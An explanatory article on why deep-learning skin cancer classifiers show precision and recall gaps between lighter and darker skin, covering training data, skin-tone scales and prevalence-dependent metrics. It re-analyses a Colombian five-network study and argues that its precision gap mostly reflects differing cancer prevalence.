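# Precision and recall gaps between skin tones in deep-learning skin cancer classifiers, and whether they persist across network architectures

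## Skin cancer classifiers, their training images and the skin-tone scales

A skin cancer classifier is a program that estimates how likely a mole or other skin lesion is to be malignant from a picture of it. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Two common measures of their quality are precision, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, and recall, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags.

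Precision and recall can differ between patients with lighter and darker skin. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on one public image collection and tested them on images from Bogotá, Colombia. All five had much lower precision on darker skin. The researchers therefore attributed the gap to the training images rather than to network design alone. That is plausible, but the two groups of patients also differ in how often they get skin cancer and which kinds they get.

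### Skin cancer in lighter and darker skin

Melanoma is a cancer of the pigment-producing cells and causes the great majority of skin cancer deaths. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are far more common and highly treatable when found early. All three are much rarer in people with darker skin. American statistics usually sort patients by race, which is only a rough stand-in for skin tone. The rates below come from a 2006 paper cited in Adamson's *Health Disparities in Skin Cancer Prevention in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They are old, but the contrast is so large that newer counts are unlikely to reverse it.

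| Cases per 100,000 people | Black | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1–2 | 50–90 | 1,500–2,000 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 3 | 15–30 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Melanoma | 1 | 4.9 | 37 |

For melanoma, the ratio between white and Black Americans is 37 to 1. Morales-Forero and colleagues cite 22 cases in white Americans and 0.9 in Black Americans, or about 24 to 1. The rates in the table also imply a different mix of cancers. Squamous cell carcinoma accounts for at least half of cases of the three cancers in Black patients and a third to a half in white patients. Melanoma accounts for roughly a fifth or a sixth in Black patients and little more than 1% in white patients.

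Doctors tend to find melanoma later in patients with darker skin. In a 2016 study that Adamson cites, Black patients with melanoma were about 2.5 times as likely as white patients to have stage IV disease at diagnosis, and only 0.69 times as likely to have stage I. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) puts melanoma survival above 95% when doctors detect the cancer early. Five-year survival is 75% once the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes and 35% once it has reached distant ones, according to figures that Kurtansky reproduces in *From Principles to Practice*. Survival curves from 2006 in Adamson's slides show lower survival for non-white patients overall. But Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* that for certain kinds of melanoma, some studies found lower survival among people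 of colour and others found higher.

Skin cancers also tend to appear in different places on darker and lighter skin. Most melanomas in darker skin are acral, meaning they grow on the palms or soles or under the nails, where sun exposure plays little part. Morales-Forero, Rueda Jaime and colleagues (2024) write in *An insight into racial bias in dermoscopy repositories* that in darker skin, basal cell carcinoma often arises on areas that clothing normally covers, and its usual signs (a pearly nodule with a distinct edge and fine visible blood vessels) can be harder to see.

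A classifier with lower recall on darker skin would miss more cancers in patients whose cancers are already diagnosed late. With lower precision, a larger share of its positive results would lead to biopsies of harmless lesions. Kinyanjui and colleagues warn that more screening of low-risk groups leads to unnecessary surgery and disfigurement.

### How a classifier is built

Most skin cancer classifiers work on dermoscopic images. A dermatoscope magnifies the lesion and removes reflection from the skin's surface, so that deeper structures become visible.

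Researchers build the classifier on a backbone, a standard published network design. This is usually a convolutional neural network, whose first layers slide small numerical filters across the image to detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and a final layer turns the result into one score per class.

Developers start with a backbone whose filters have already been trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and then continue the training on images of skin lesions, a stage called fine-tuning. This has become standard practice because labelled skin images are scarce, as *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) explains, and the general features from ImageNet give the network a head start. Some developers freeze the early layers and retrain only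 the later ones, while others retrain everything.

Kinyanjui and colleagues trained a classifier in a typical way. They started with a DenseNet-201 with ImageNet weights and froze its early layers up to the end of the first large block. They trained the rest on 80% of a set of 10,015 lesion images and kept 20% for checking. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the error between the network's output and the correct diagnosis, and errors on each diagnosis counted in inverse proportion to how often it occurred. Without such a correction, a network can do well by favouring the most common diagnosis, since answering "mole" every time would be right for two-thirds of the images in this set. After about 140 passes through the training data, the network chose the correct diagnosis out of seven for 86.9% of the held-out images, or 81.4% when every diagnosis counted equally.

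To get a yes-or-no answer, developers group the diagnoses into benign and malignant. The network then gives each lesion a malignancy score between 0 and 1, and the program flags lesions that score above a threshold the developer chooses, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more benign lesions. Developers normally use one threshold for all patients, so if benign lesions on darker skin tend to receive higher scores than those on lighter skin, a larger share of them will be flagged.

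The five backbones in the Colombian study differ mainly in how their layers connect and how much computation they need:

- VGG-16, the oldest, is a plain stack of 16 trainable layers in which each layer feeds only the next, and it has by far the most weights of the five.
- ResNet-50 is deeper, with 50 layers, and has shortcut connections that carry the input of a block past it, which keeps the training signal from fading on its way through the stack.
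- DenseNet-121 extends the shortcuts: within a block, every layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it.
- MobileNet-V2 splits each convolution into cheaper steps so that the network can run on a phone.
- EfficientNet-V2-B0 is the smallest member of a family whose designers balanced depth, width and image resolution against one another and also aimed for fast training.

All five are convolutional networks, so they are closer relatives than the list may suggest.

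### HAM10000 and the ISIC archive

The Colombian study trained all its networks on HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images"). *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, calls it the most widely used public benchmark for classifying skin lesions. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler assembled its 10,015 dermoscopic images from 20 years of records at two sites (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). One was the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna, which receives patients at high risk of melanoma, many with a large number of moles. The other was Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, whose patients typically have severe, long-standing sun damage.

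The images fall into seven classes. The last column shows how Morales-Forero and colleagues merged them for the Colombian test.

| Class | Images | Share | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevi (moles) | 6,705 | 66.9% | benign |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.1% | malignant |
| Benign keratoses | 1,099 | 11.0% | benign |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.1% | malignant |
| Actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease | 327 | 3.3% | malignant |
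| Vascular lesions | 142 | 1.4% | benign |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.1% | benign |

That merging classes 1,954 images, or 19.5%, as malignant. What counts as malignant is partly a matter of choice. Tschandl and colleagues report that some authors regard actinic keratoses, which are scaly patches caused by sun exposure, as precursors of cancer rather than cancer. *CAMEO* counts only melanoma as positive, so 11.1% of the same images are positive and basal cell carcinoma is negative.

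Pathologists confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses by examining tissue. The rest, all of benign lesions, were based on follow-up that showed no change, independent agreement between two experts, or microscopy of the living skin. Some lesions appear in several photographs. Developers should therefore put all photographs of a lesion in either the training set or the test set, as *CAMEO* does, so that the network isn't tested on lesions it has already trained on.

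Each HAM10000 record gives the diagnosis, how it was confirmed, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's body site. The records don't include skin tone or ethnicity, so they are not enough on their own to check whether a classifier does equally well on light and dark skin in its images.

Tschandl and colleagues released the collection through the ISIC Archive, a public repository run by the imaging collaboration, which has held competitions for lesion classifiers since 2016. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, nearly all of them moles or melanomas. It has since grown to 549,575 public images in 53 public datasets, by Kurtansky's count. "The ISIC dataset" in a research paper can therefore mean any of several subsets, with different diagnoses and different patients. Newer subsets have begun to record skin tone. MILK10k pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic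 image for each of 5,240 lesions and grades skin tone from 0 (very dark) to 5 (very light). ISIC deliberately kept this grading separate from the older Fitzpatrick types.

### Fitzpatrick types and the individual typology angle

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which is very fair and always burns, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and never burns. Studies of classifiers commonly group types I to III as lighter skin and types IV to VI as darker skin, although many estimates of a dataset's skin-tone makeup count only types V and VI as dark.

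According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), dermatologists designed the Fitzpatrick scale to judge how easily a patient would burn during phototherapy, a treatment with ultraviolet light, not to measure skin colour. They assigned types based on skin, hair and eye colour and a history of sunburn. The scale began with four types, and the types for darker skin came later. It still has few types for dark skin, so people with visibly different skin colours can share one. Annotators who assign a type from a photograph are also guessing how the person's skin reacts to sunlight, which the photograph does not show.

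The individual typology angle, or ITA, avoids the question of sunburn and works from colour alone. The program first converts the pixels of healthy skin around the lesion to a colour system in which L stands for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b for the balance between blue and yellow. It then computes:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

For skin with L = 65 and b = 18, the fraction is 15/18, or 0.83, and the angle is 39.8°. Higher angles mean lighter skin, and skin with L below 50 and a positive b has a negative angle. Under Kinyanjui and colleagues' cut-offs, anything above 55° is very light, 39.8° is in the upper half of the intermediate band, and anything at or below 10° is dark. Other researchers use different cut-offs, and *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) finds no consensus on them. It also finds high uncertainty in any conversion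 from ITA to Fitzpatrick type, which is to be expected because ITA describes colour and Fitzpatrick type describes how skin reacts to sun.

### How much darker skin the training images contain

HAM10000 has no skin-tone field, so in a 2024 audit Morales-Forero and colleagues estimated skin tone from the images. They sampled a small square near each of the four corners of each image, where healthy skin is most likely, and took the median colour. They then corrected it slightly for differences in white balance and ranked all 10,015 images from darkest to lightest. Fewer than 5% of the images showed dark skin and more than 90% showed fair skin.

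Five dermatologists checked a random tenth of the images and found that in about 4.9% of cases the squares had probably included a shadow or part of the lesion. That error rate is as large as the share of dark skin the audit measured. Because shadows and lesions are darker than the surrounding skin, such errors would inflate the dark-skin count. Two other effects lower it, because the dermatoscope's lamp makes skin look lighter and lesions in darker-skinned patients often occur on pale areas such as the palms and soles. The 5% figure is therefore best read as showing that very few of the images contain dark skin, rather than as a precise share.

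Other methods also classify most of the same images as lighter skin. Kinyanjui and colleagues found that most had an ITA between 34.5° and 48°. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) places most of them in Fitzpatrick types I and II, and cautions that so few darker examples leave little statistical power to detect a difference in performance.

Estimates for the wider ISIC archive vary more. Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, trained a network on skin colours that others had measured with a colorimeter, which reads colour directly, and on Fitzpatrick types that experts had assigned in person. The network classified 0.9% of the 33,126 images in the ISIC 2020 set as types V and VI, and 0.6% of MILK10k. Shabu and colleagues used ITA on a different ISIC subset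 and counted 1,407 dark-skin images out of 17,728, or 7.9%. The estimates differ partly because the images differ, and perhaps also because of the method, since simple averages of pixel colour track measured skin colour poorly. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, put types V and VI at 5.8% of 1.1 million public skin images of all kinds, compared with 43.8% in their baseline for dermatology patients worldwide. Most of the skin types for those images were also estimated by a model.

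The 2024 audit also found that HAM10000 has no class for invasive squamous cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer in Black populations, or for dermatosis papulosa nigra, a harmless growth that is more common in darker skin. Acral melanomas have no label of their own, so developers cannot test a classifier on them separately. Some of these omissions follow from the collection's rules. Tschandl and colleagues accepted only pigmented lesions, and invasive squamous cell carcinoma usually has no pigment. They also excluded lesions under the nails, one of the sites where acral melanoma grows.

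In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero and colleagues concede that a 5% share for darker skin may fairly reflect the population the images came from, because skin cancer is much rarer in darker skin. They argue that a proportional share still does not guarantee good predictions, and the small number of images supports this. Five per cent of HAM10000 is about 500 images. If malignant lesions were as frequent among those as in the whole collection, a network would have had only about 100 examples of cancer on darker skin to learn from, spread over three diseases.

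## How precision and recall are computed for a subgroup

To measure a gap between skin tones, researchers run a classifier on test images with known diagnoses. They split the results by skin tone and compute the same metrics for each group. The gap is the difference in one metric between the two groups.

### The four outcomes

Each lesion in a group falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

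| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | true positive (TP): cancer caught | false negative (FN): cancer missed |
| Benign | false positive (FP): false alarm | true negative (TN): correctly left alone |

The metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

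The false positive rate is the share of benign lesions that the classifier flags as malignant, which equals 1 − specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so when the two differ, it is closer to the lower one.

At 80% recall, a classifier misses one in five cancers, and those patients may go without a biopsy. At 25% precision, three out of four lesions it flags are benign. The two measures are easy to confuse. In their introduction, Morales-Forero and colleagues explain low precision on darker skin as a tendency to classify cancers as benign, but that describes low recall. Their ResNet-50's precision fell from 89.7% on lighter skin to 48.4% on darker skin, which means that a larger share of the lesions it flagged on darker skin were benign.

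### Precision depends on prevalence

Recall uses only the malignant lesions in a group, and specificity uses only the benign ones. Precision uses both, so it depends on how many of each the group contains.

Take a group of N lesions. It contains N × prevalence cancers, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. It also contains N × (1 − prevalence) benign lesions, and the classifier wrongly flags a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the flagged cancers by everything flagged cancels N and leaves:

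precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and 70% specificity in two groups of 1,000 lesions each, and the groups differ only in prevalence:

| | 40% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 400 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 360 | 90 |
| Cancers missed | 40 | 10 |
| Benign lesions | 600 | 900 |
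| Benign lesions flagged | 180 | 270 |
| Precision | 360/540 = 67% | 90/360 = 25% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

A cancer has the same chance of being caught in either group, and a benign lesion has the same chance of a false alarm, yet precision differs by 42 percentage points. For this reason, *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, warns against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the condition is equally common in the populations tested. The same warning applies to comparing one classifier's precision between two groups of patients.

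The prevalence in the formula is the test set's prevalence, which depends on how researchers collected the images. A set made up mostly of biopsied lesions contains a much higher proportion of cancer than a clinic's ordinary caseload. Skin cancer is rarer in darker skin, but readers cannot predict the direction of a precision gap in a given study from that fact alone. They need the number of malignant and benign lesions in each group.

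### Prevalence-adjusted precision

The remedy is to use the same prevalence in the formula for both groups. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call the result calibrated precision and suggest using the average prevalence across the groups. In the example, the average is 25%, which gives a precision of 50% in both groups. Their version of the formula reweights the false-alarm counts. It doubles the 180 false alarms in the 40% group to 360 and divides the 270 in the 10% group by three to get 90, so that false alarms equal caught cancers in each group.

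If a precision gap remains after adjusting both groups to the same prevalence, the classifier's recall, specificity or both differ between the groups. The prevalence chosen affects the size of the remaining gap but not its direction.

Another option is to give each group its own real-world prevalence. *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* does this for Alzheimer's disease, using US rates that range from 10.3% in people of European ancestry to 13.8% in African Americans. The resulting precision estimates how likely a patient in each group is to have the disease after a positive result, whereas a common prevalence helps to compare the classifier's performance across groups.

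Both calculations assume that recall and specificity do not change with prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as stable for practical purposes but notes that characteristics of the population can change them. If one group has different kinds of cancer as well as fewer cancers, adjusting for prevalence corrects only for the difference in the number of cancers.

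### F1, AUC-PR and AUC-ROC

F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so it also varies with prevalence, as the table shows. AUC-PR varies with prevalence too, because it is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUC-ROC is the area under a similar curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Recall is computed only from malignant lesions and the false positive rate only from benign ones, so AUC-ROC doesn't vary with prevalence.

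McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas into comparable form:

AUC-ROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share of all lesions flagged)

Both averages are taken over thresholds set at the scores of the malignant lesions. A classifier that assigns scores at random flags benign lesions at the same rate as all lesions, so the fraction in the second formula is 1 and AUC-PR equals prevalence. Chance-level AUC-PR is therefore 0.40 in one group of the example and 0.10 in the other, while chance-level AUC-ROC is 0.50 in both.

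McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing a model by its overall AUC-PR can widen gaps between groups. They simulated two groups with 5% and 1% prevalence and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved the overall metric. Optimizing AUC-PR mainly benefited the higher-prevalence group, and in one version of the experiment the other group's AUC-ROC fell. Optimizing AUC-ROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, none of which contained images, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and matched the theory where prevalence differed more.

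A weakness of AUC-ROC is that it gives false alarms little weight when cancer is rare. In a group of 10,000 lesions, 100 of them cancerous, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate barely changes AUC-ROC but adds 99 false alarms, almost one for every cancer.

### One threshold for two groups

Two groups can have equal AUC-ROC but different recall. AUC-ROC measures only whether malignant lesions score higher than benign lesions in the same group. Recall also depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold.

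Suppose the scores of benign and malignant lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, with the malignant average 1.8 standard deviations higher. AUC-ROC is then 0.90, and a suitable threshold gives the 90% recall and 70% specificity of the earlier example. Suppose also that in another group every lesion scores half a standard deviation lower. The lesions keep the same order, so AUC-ROC is still 0.90. But at the same threshold, recall drops to 78% and specificity rises to 85%. Precision at 25% prevalence rises from 50% to 63%.

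Shifting a group's scores up or down usually moves recall and prevalence-adjusted precision in opposite directions. If both are clearly lower in one group, the classifier is probably worse at telling that group's malignant and benign lesions apart, and changing the decision threshold won't fix that.

The best evidence on threshold effects comes from a chest X-ray study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, one of the backbones in the Colombian study, to detect fluid around the lungs. On one large dataset, AUC-ROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients. With the same threshold for both groups, recall was 84% and the false positive rate was 22% for White patients, compared with 79% and 15% for Black patients.

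Fluid was present in 27% of the White patients' test images and 17% of the Black patients'. At those rates, precision works out to about 59% for White patients and 52% for Black patients. If the rate were 27% in both groups, precision for Black patients would be about 66%, which would reverse the precision gap but leave the recall gap unchanged.

Glocker and colleagues also resampled their test images so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence. Some differences in error rates nearly vanished, but recall for fluid around the lungs still differed between groups (85% versus 80%).

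Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, repeated the comparison with 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant race gap in AUC-ROC, but the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. They also tested eight skin lesion models on Fitzpatrick types I–II, III–IV and V–VI and found no significant gap in AUC-ROC, recall or false positive rate. This is weak evidence of equality, because an AUC-ROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.07 to be significant.

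Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing the threshold. For skin lesions, separate thresholds would require the program to know or estimate each patient's skin tone.

### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

With unequal prevalence, some gap is unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this while studying COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Its developer replied that its precision was the same for both. Both were right. Rearranging the precision formula gives Chouldechova's equation:

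false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. This holds for any classifier that catches some true cases and raises some false alarms. Prevalence differed in the data Chouldechova used, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

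In the skin cancer example, raising precision in the 10% group to 67% without losing recall would require a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 30% in the other group. The classifier would have to be far better at recognising benign lesions in the 10% group than in the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

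- Calibration: of the patients in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% have the disease. Without this, a doctor would have reason to read the same score differently for different groups.
- Balance for the positive class: patients with the disease have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: patients without it have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prevalence is equal across groups or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including a doctor's judgement.

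Under these theorems, a classifier can still have equal recall and equal specificity in both groups, and the formula then gives the exact precision gap to expect. Any larger precision gap needs another explanation, as does any recall gap.

### Which gap matters to patients

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that metrics should be chosen according to the harm each error does. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy, so there is a strong case for prioritizing recall. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues make a similar case for chest X-rays in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. Their models wrongly labelled under-served patients as healthy more often than other patients, and as ill less often. Glocker and colleagues reply that this pattern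 can come from the make-up of the test set and a shared threshold, so it does not necessarily mean the model is worse for those patients. They agree that it still matters in the clinic, because missing a patient's disease harms them whatever the cause.

Specificity matters to patients with benign lesions, who far outnumber those with cancer, because it determines how many of them get a false alarm. Precision matters once a lesion has been flagged, when the patient and doctor want to know how likely cancer is. Unadjusted precision is the right figure for this if the test set resembles the clinic's patients. In the 10% group, doctors would biopsy three harmless lesions for every cancer they found, which is a real burden even though prevalence explains it. Adjusted precision and AUC-ROC are more useful to developers testing whether the network itself performs worse on darker skin.

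### How many cancers a comparison needs

Recall is computed only from the malignant lesions in a group, so a test set can contain hundreds of images of darker skin and still give an imprecise estimate of recall if few of them show cancer. If a classifier detects 18 of 20 cancers, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%. These are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses. Precision estimates are also imprecise when a classifier flags few lesions in a group.

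Researchers can work out in advance how many cancers they need. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, with a 5% risk of a false finding when there is none. For two separate groups the approximate formula is:

cancers per group = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two recalls, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and error risk. For 90% against 80%, the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 cancers in each group. Detecting a smaller gap requires more cancers. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives 435 per group to distinguish 95% from 90%. Dividing the number of cancers by their prevalence gives the number of lesions to collect, so 200 cancers would require 500 lesions at 40% prevalence and 2,000 at 10%.

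With only 50 cancers per group, recall would have to fall from 90% to below 70% for a study to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A small study may therefore find no significant gap in recall even when the real gap is large.

A common error is to treat several photographs of the same patient as independent evidence, which makes chance differences look significant. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among their X-ray patients, so that any gap was due to chance. Tests that treated every image as independent found a significant gap in the false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with 5% for tests that accounted for repeated images.

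Testing many metrics and networks also makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five networks and three metrics make 15 comparisons, so each would need a p-value below about 0.003. Results from five networks tested on the same images are also not independent. If the few benign lesions on darker skin in a test set are unusually hard to classify, all five networks are likely to have low precision for darker skin.

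## Five networks tested on lighter and darker skin in Colombia

Morales-Forero and colleagues posted *Predictive Representativity* in July 2025. The precision of all five of their networks was 40 to 46 percentage points lower on darker skin than on lighter skin, and the researchers attributed this gap to the training images. But cancer was more than twice as common among the lighter-skin test images as among the darker-skin ones, which accounts for most of the gap.

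### How the researchers ran the test

HAM10000 does not record skin tone, so the researchers compared the groups on the BOSQUE test set, a collection of dermoscopic images from Bogotá that Universidad El Bosque's dermatology group assembled. The images come from consultations and outreach campaigns, and each has a diagnosis and a Fitzpatrick type. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is not random and may not represent Colombia as a whole.

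Accounts of the set differ in several details. Morales-Forero and colleagues give 167 images in their introduction and 165 in their methods and results, and only 165 fits their published rates. Jaramillo Arboleda, Sanchez Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *BOSQUE Test set*, released 151 images to the public, so anyone who repeats the test on those will get somewhat different numbers. The public record lists a histological diagnosis (one based on tissue under a microscope) for each image, but according to the July paper, biopsies confirmed only some of the diagnoses.

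Of the 165 images, 107 show lighter skin and 58 show darker skin. The methods section defines lighter skin as types I to III, but the introduction lists only types II and III, so the set may contain no type I skin.

The researchers trained all five backbones on HAM10000 alone, with its seven classes merged into benign and malignant. Because there were fewer malignant images, they repeated some of these during training (oversampling) and gave errors on malignant images more weight. They also rotated and rescaled images and varied the lighting, a common way to make a network less sensitive to how a photograph was taken. They chose not to artificially darken the skin in existing images, because they thought this would fail to reproduce the textures and lesion patterns of real darker skin and might add misleading artefacts.

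### Predictive representativity

The paper's title refers to a measure that the researchers propose for auditing classifiers. They would judge representativity by a classifier's predictions in each subgroup instead of by the composition of its training data, because a proportional training set does not guarantee good predictions for every group.

They define predictive representativity, or PR, as:

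PR = average divergence in the subgroup − average divergence in the whole population

Divergence measures how far the predictions are from the true diagnoses. The researchers allow several ways to calculate it, and the simplest for yes-or-no predictions is total variation, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. With total variation, PR is the subgroup's error rate minus the overall error rate, so a positive value means that the classifier does worse in the subgroup than overall. ResNet-50 was wrong on 34.5% of darker-skin lesions and 22.4% of all lesions, so its PR for darker skin is 12.1 percentage points. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another option, becomes infinite after a single wrong yes-or-no answer, so it is usable only with predicted probabilities.

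In the Colombian test, they used a version based on ordinary metrics:

PR for a metric = its value in the subgroup − its value in the whole test set

The sign now has the opposite meaning, because higher precision or recall is better. ResNet-50's precision was 78.0% overall, 89.7% on lighter skin and 48.4% on darker skin. Its PR for precision is therefore +11.8 points for lighter skin and −29.6 points for darker skin. The subgroup gap is the difference between these values, about 41 points.

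The researchers also propose an external transportability criterion for whether a classifier remains fair when doctors use it in a new population. A classifier that does well overall in that population passes if the absolute value of its PR for the subgroup is below a tolerance, ε, which clinicians and other stakeholders are supposed to choose in advance. The researchers report that their networks "failed to meet a standard PR tolerance", but don't give its value. Because the criterion uses the absolute value, a subgroup can also fail by doing better than average. At a tolerance of 10 points, ResNet-50's precision would fail for both lighter and darker skin.

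The measure has the same strengths and weaknesses as the metric it is calculated from. The researchers' worked example of a disease test uses recall and specificity, which do not depend directly on prevalence. Their skin cancer study puts most weight on precision, which does depend directly on prevalence, so PR for precision can be far from zero even when the groups differ only in prevalence.

### The reported results

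The table gives each metric for lighter and then darker skin.

| Backbone | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% / 48.4% | 88.6% / 78.9% | 71.4% / 59.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.5% / 41.5% | 94.9% / 89.5% | 39.3% / 38.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 83.5% / 40.0% | 89.9% / 94.7% | 50.0% / 30.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2-B0 | 79.8% / 34.1% | 84.8% / 73.7% | 39.3% / 30.8% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% / 31.6% | 97.5% / 94.7% | 10.7% / 0.0% |

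The precision gap was statistically significant in every network, with p-values below 0.001. Every network also had significant gaps in AUC-PR, F1 and accuracy (the share of all lesions classified correctly). No network had a significant gap in recall or AUC-ROC, and only MobileNet-V2 and VGG-16 had one in specificity.

A difference in prevalence would produce this pattern. Precision, AUC-PR and F1 all vary with prevalence. Accuracy does too here, because the networks classified cancers correctly more often than benign lesions, so their accuracy is higher in a group with more cancers. The three metrics with few or no significant gaps do not depend directly on prevalence.

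Morales-Forero and colleagues write in their introduction that all five networks had lower precision and lower recall on darker skin. But in their results, MobileNet-V2 had higher recall on darker skin, meaning it caught a larger share of the cancers. They also treat the low precision as a sign of missed cancers, which only recall measures.

Their main inference is that the training data must be responsible, and not network design alone, because the gaps "persisted across architectures". They add that a network can hardly learn what cancer looks like on darker skin from so few examples. They recommend adding more real images of darker skin to training sets, so that its share there exceeds its share of the population. The study did not test this, because all five networks were trained on the same images.

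### Rebuilding the counts

The researchers do not report how many lesions in each group were malignant, but the number follows from their rates. The calculations from here on are not in their paper. They start from the fact that accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For ResNet-50 on lighter skin, accuracy was 0.841, recall 0.886 and specificity 0.714. These rates imply a prevalence of (0.841 − 0.714) / (0.886 − 0.714), or 0.74, which is 79 of the 107 lesions. On darker skin, the same calculation gives (0.655 − 0.590) / (0.789 − 0.590), or 0.33, which is 19 of the 58. With these totals, the rates of all five networks match whole numbers of lesions to three decimal places.

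| Backbone | Lighter: cancers caught (of 79) | Lighter: false alarms (of 28) | Darker: cancers caught (of 19) | Darker: false alarms (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71 | 14 | 18 | 27 |
| EfficientNet-V2-B0 | 67 | 17 | 14 | 27 |
| VGG-16 | 77 | 25 | 18 | 39 |

Of the lighter-skin lesions, 74% were malignant, compared with 33% of the darker-skin lesions. A program that flagged every lesion as malignant would have these same percentages as its precision on each group. Its precision gap would therefore be 41 points, about the same as ResNet-50's.

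VGG-16 flagged nearly every lesion, 159 of 165, including 57 of the 58 on darker skin. The one it didn't flag on darker skin was a cancer, so it wrongly flagged every benign lesion in that group. Its precision on darker skin was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.8% that flagging every lesion would give. EfficientNet-V2-B0's precision was slightly above that baseline, at 34.1%. For these two networks, a flag on darker skin was almost no help in judging whether the lesion was cancer. VGG-16's flags were nearly as uninformative on lighter skin, where its precision was 75.5% against a baseline of 73.8%.

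VGG-16's AUC-ROC on darker skin was 0.613, so it tended to rank malignant lesions slightly above benign ones. But its threshold was much too low for the Bogotá images, so its results provide little evidence about skin tone. A higher threshold would have separated malignant from benign lesions a little.

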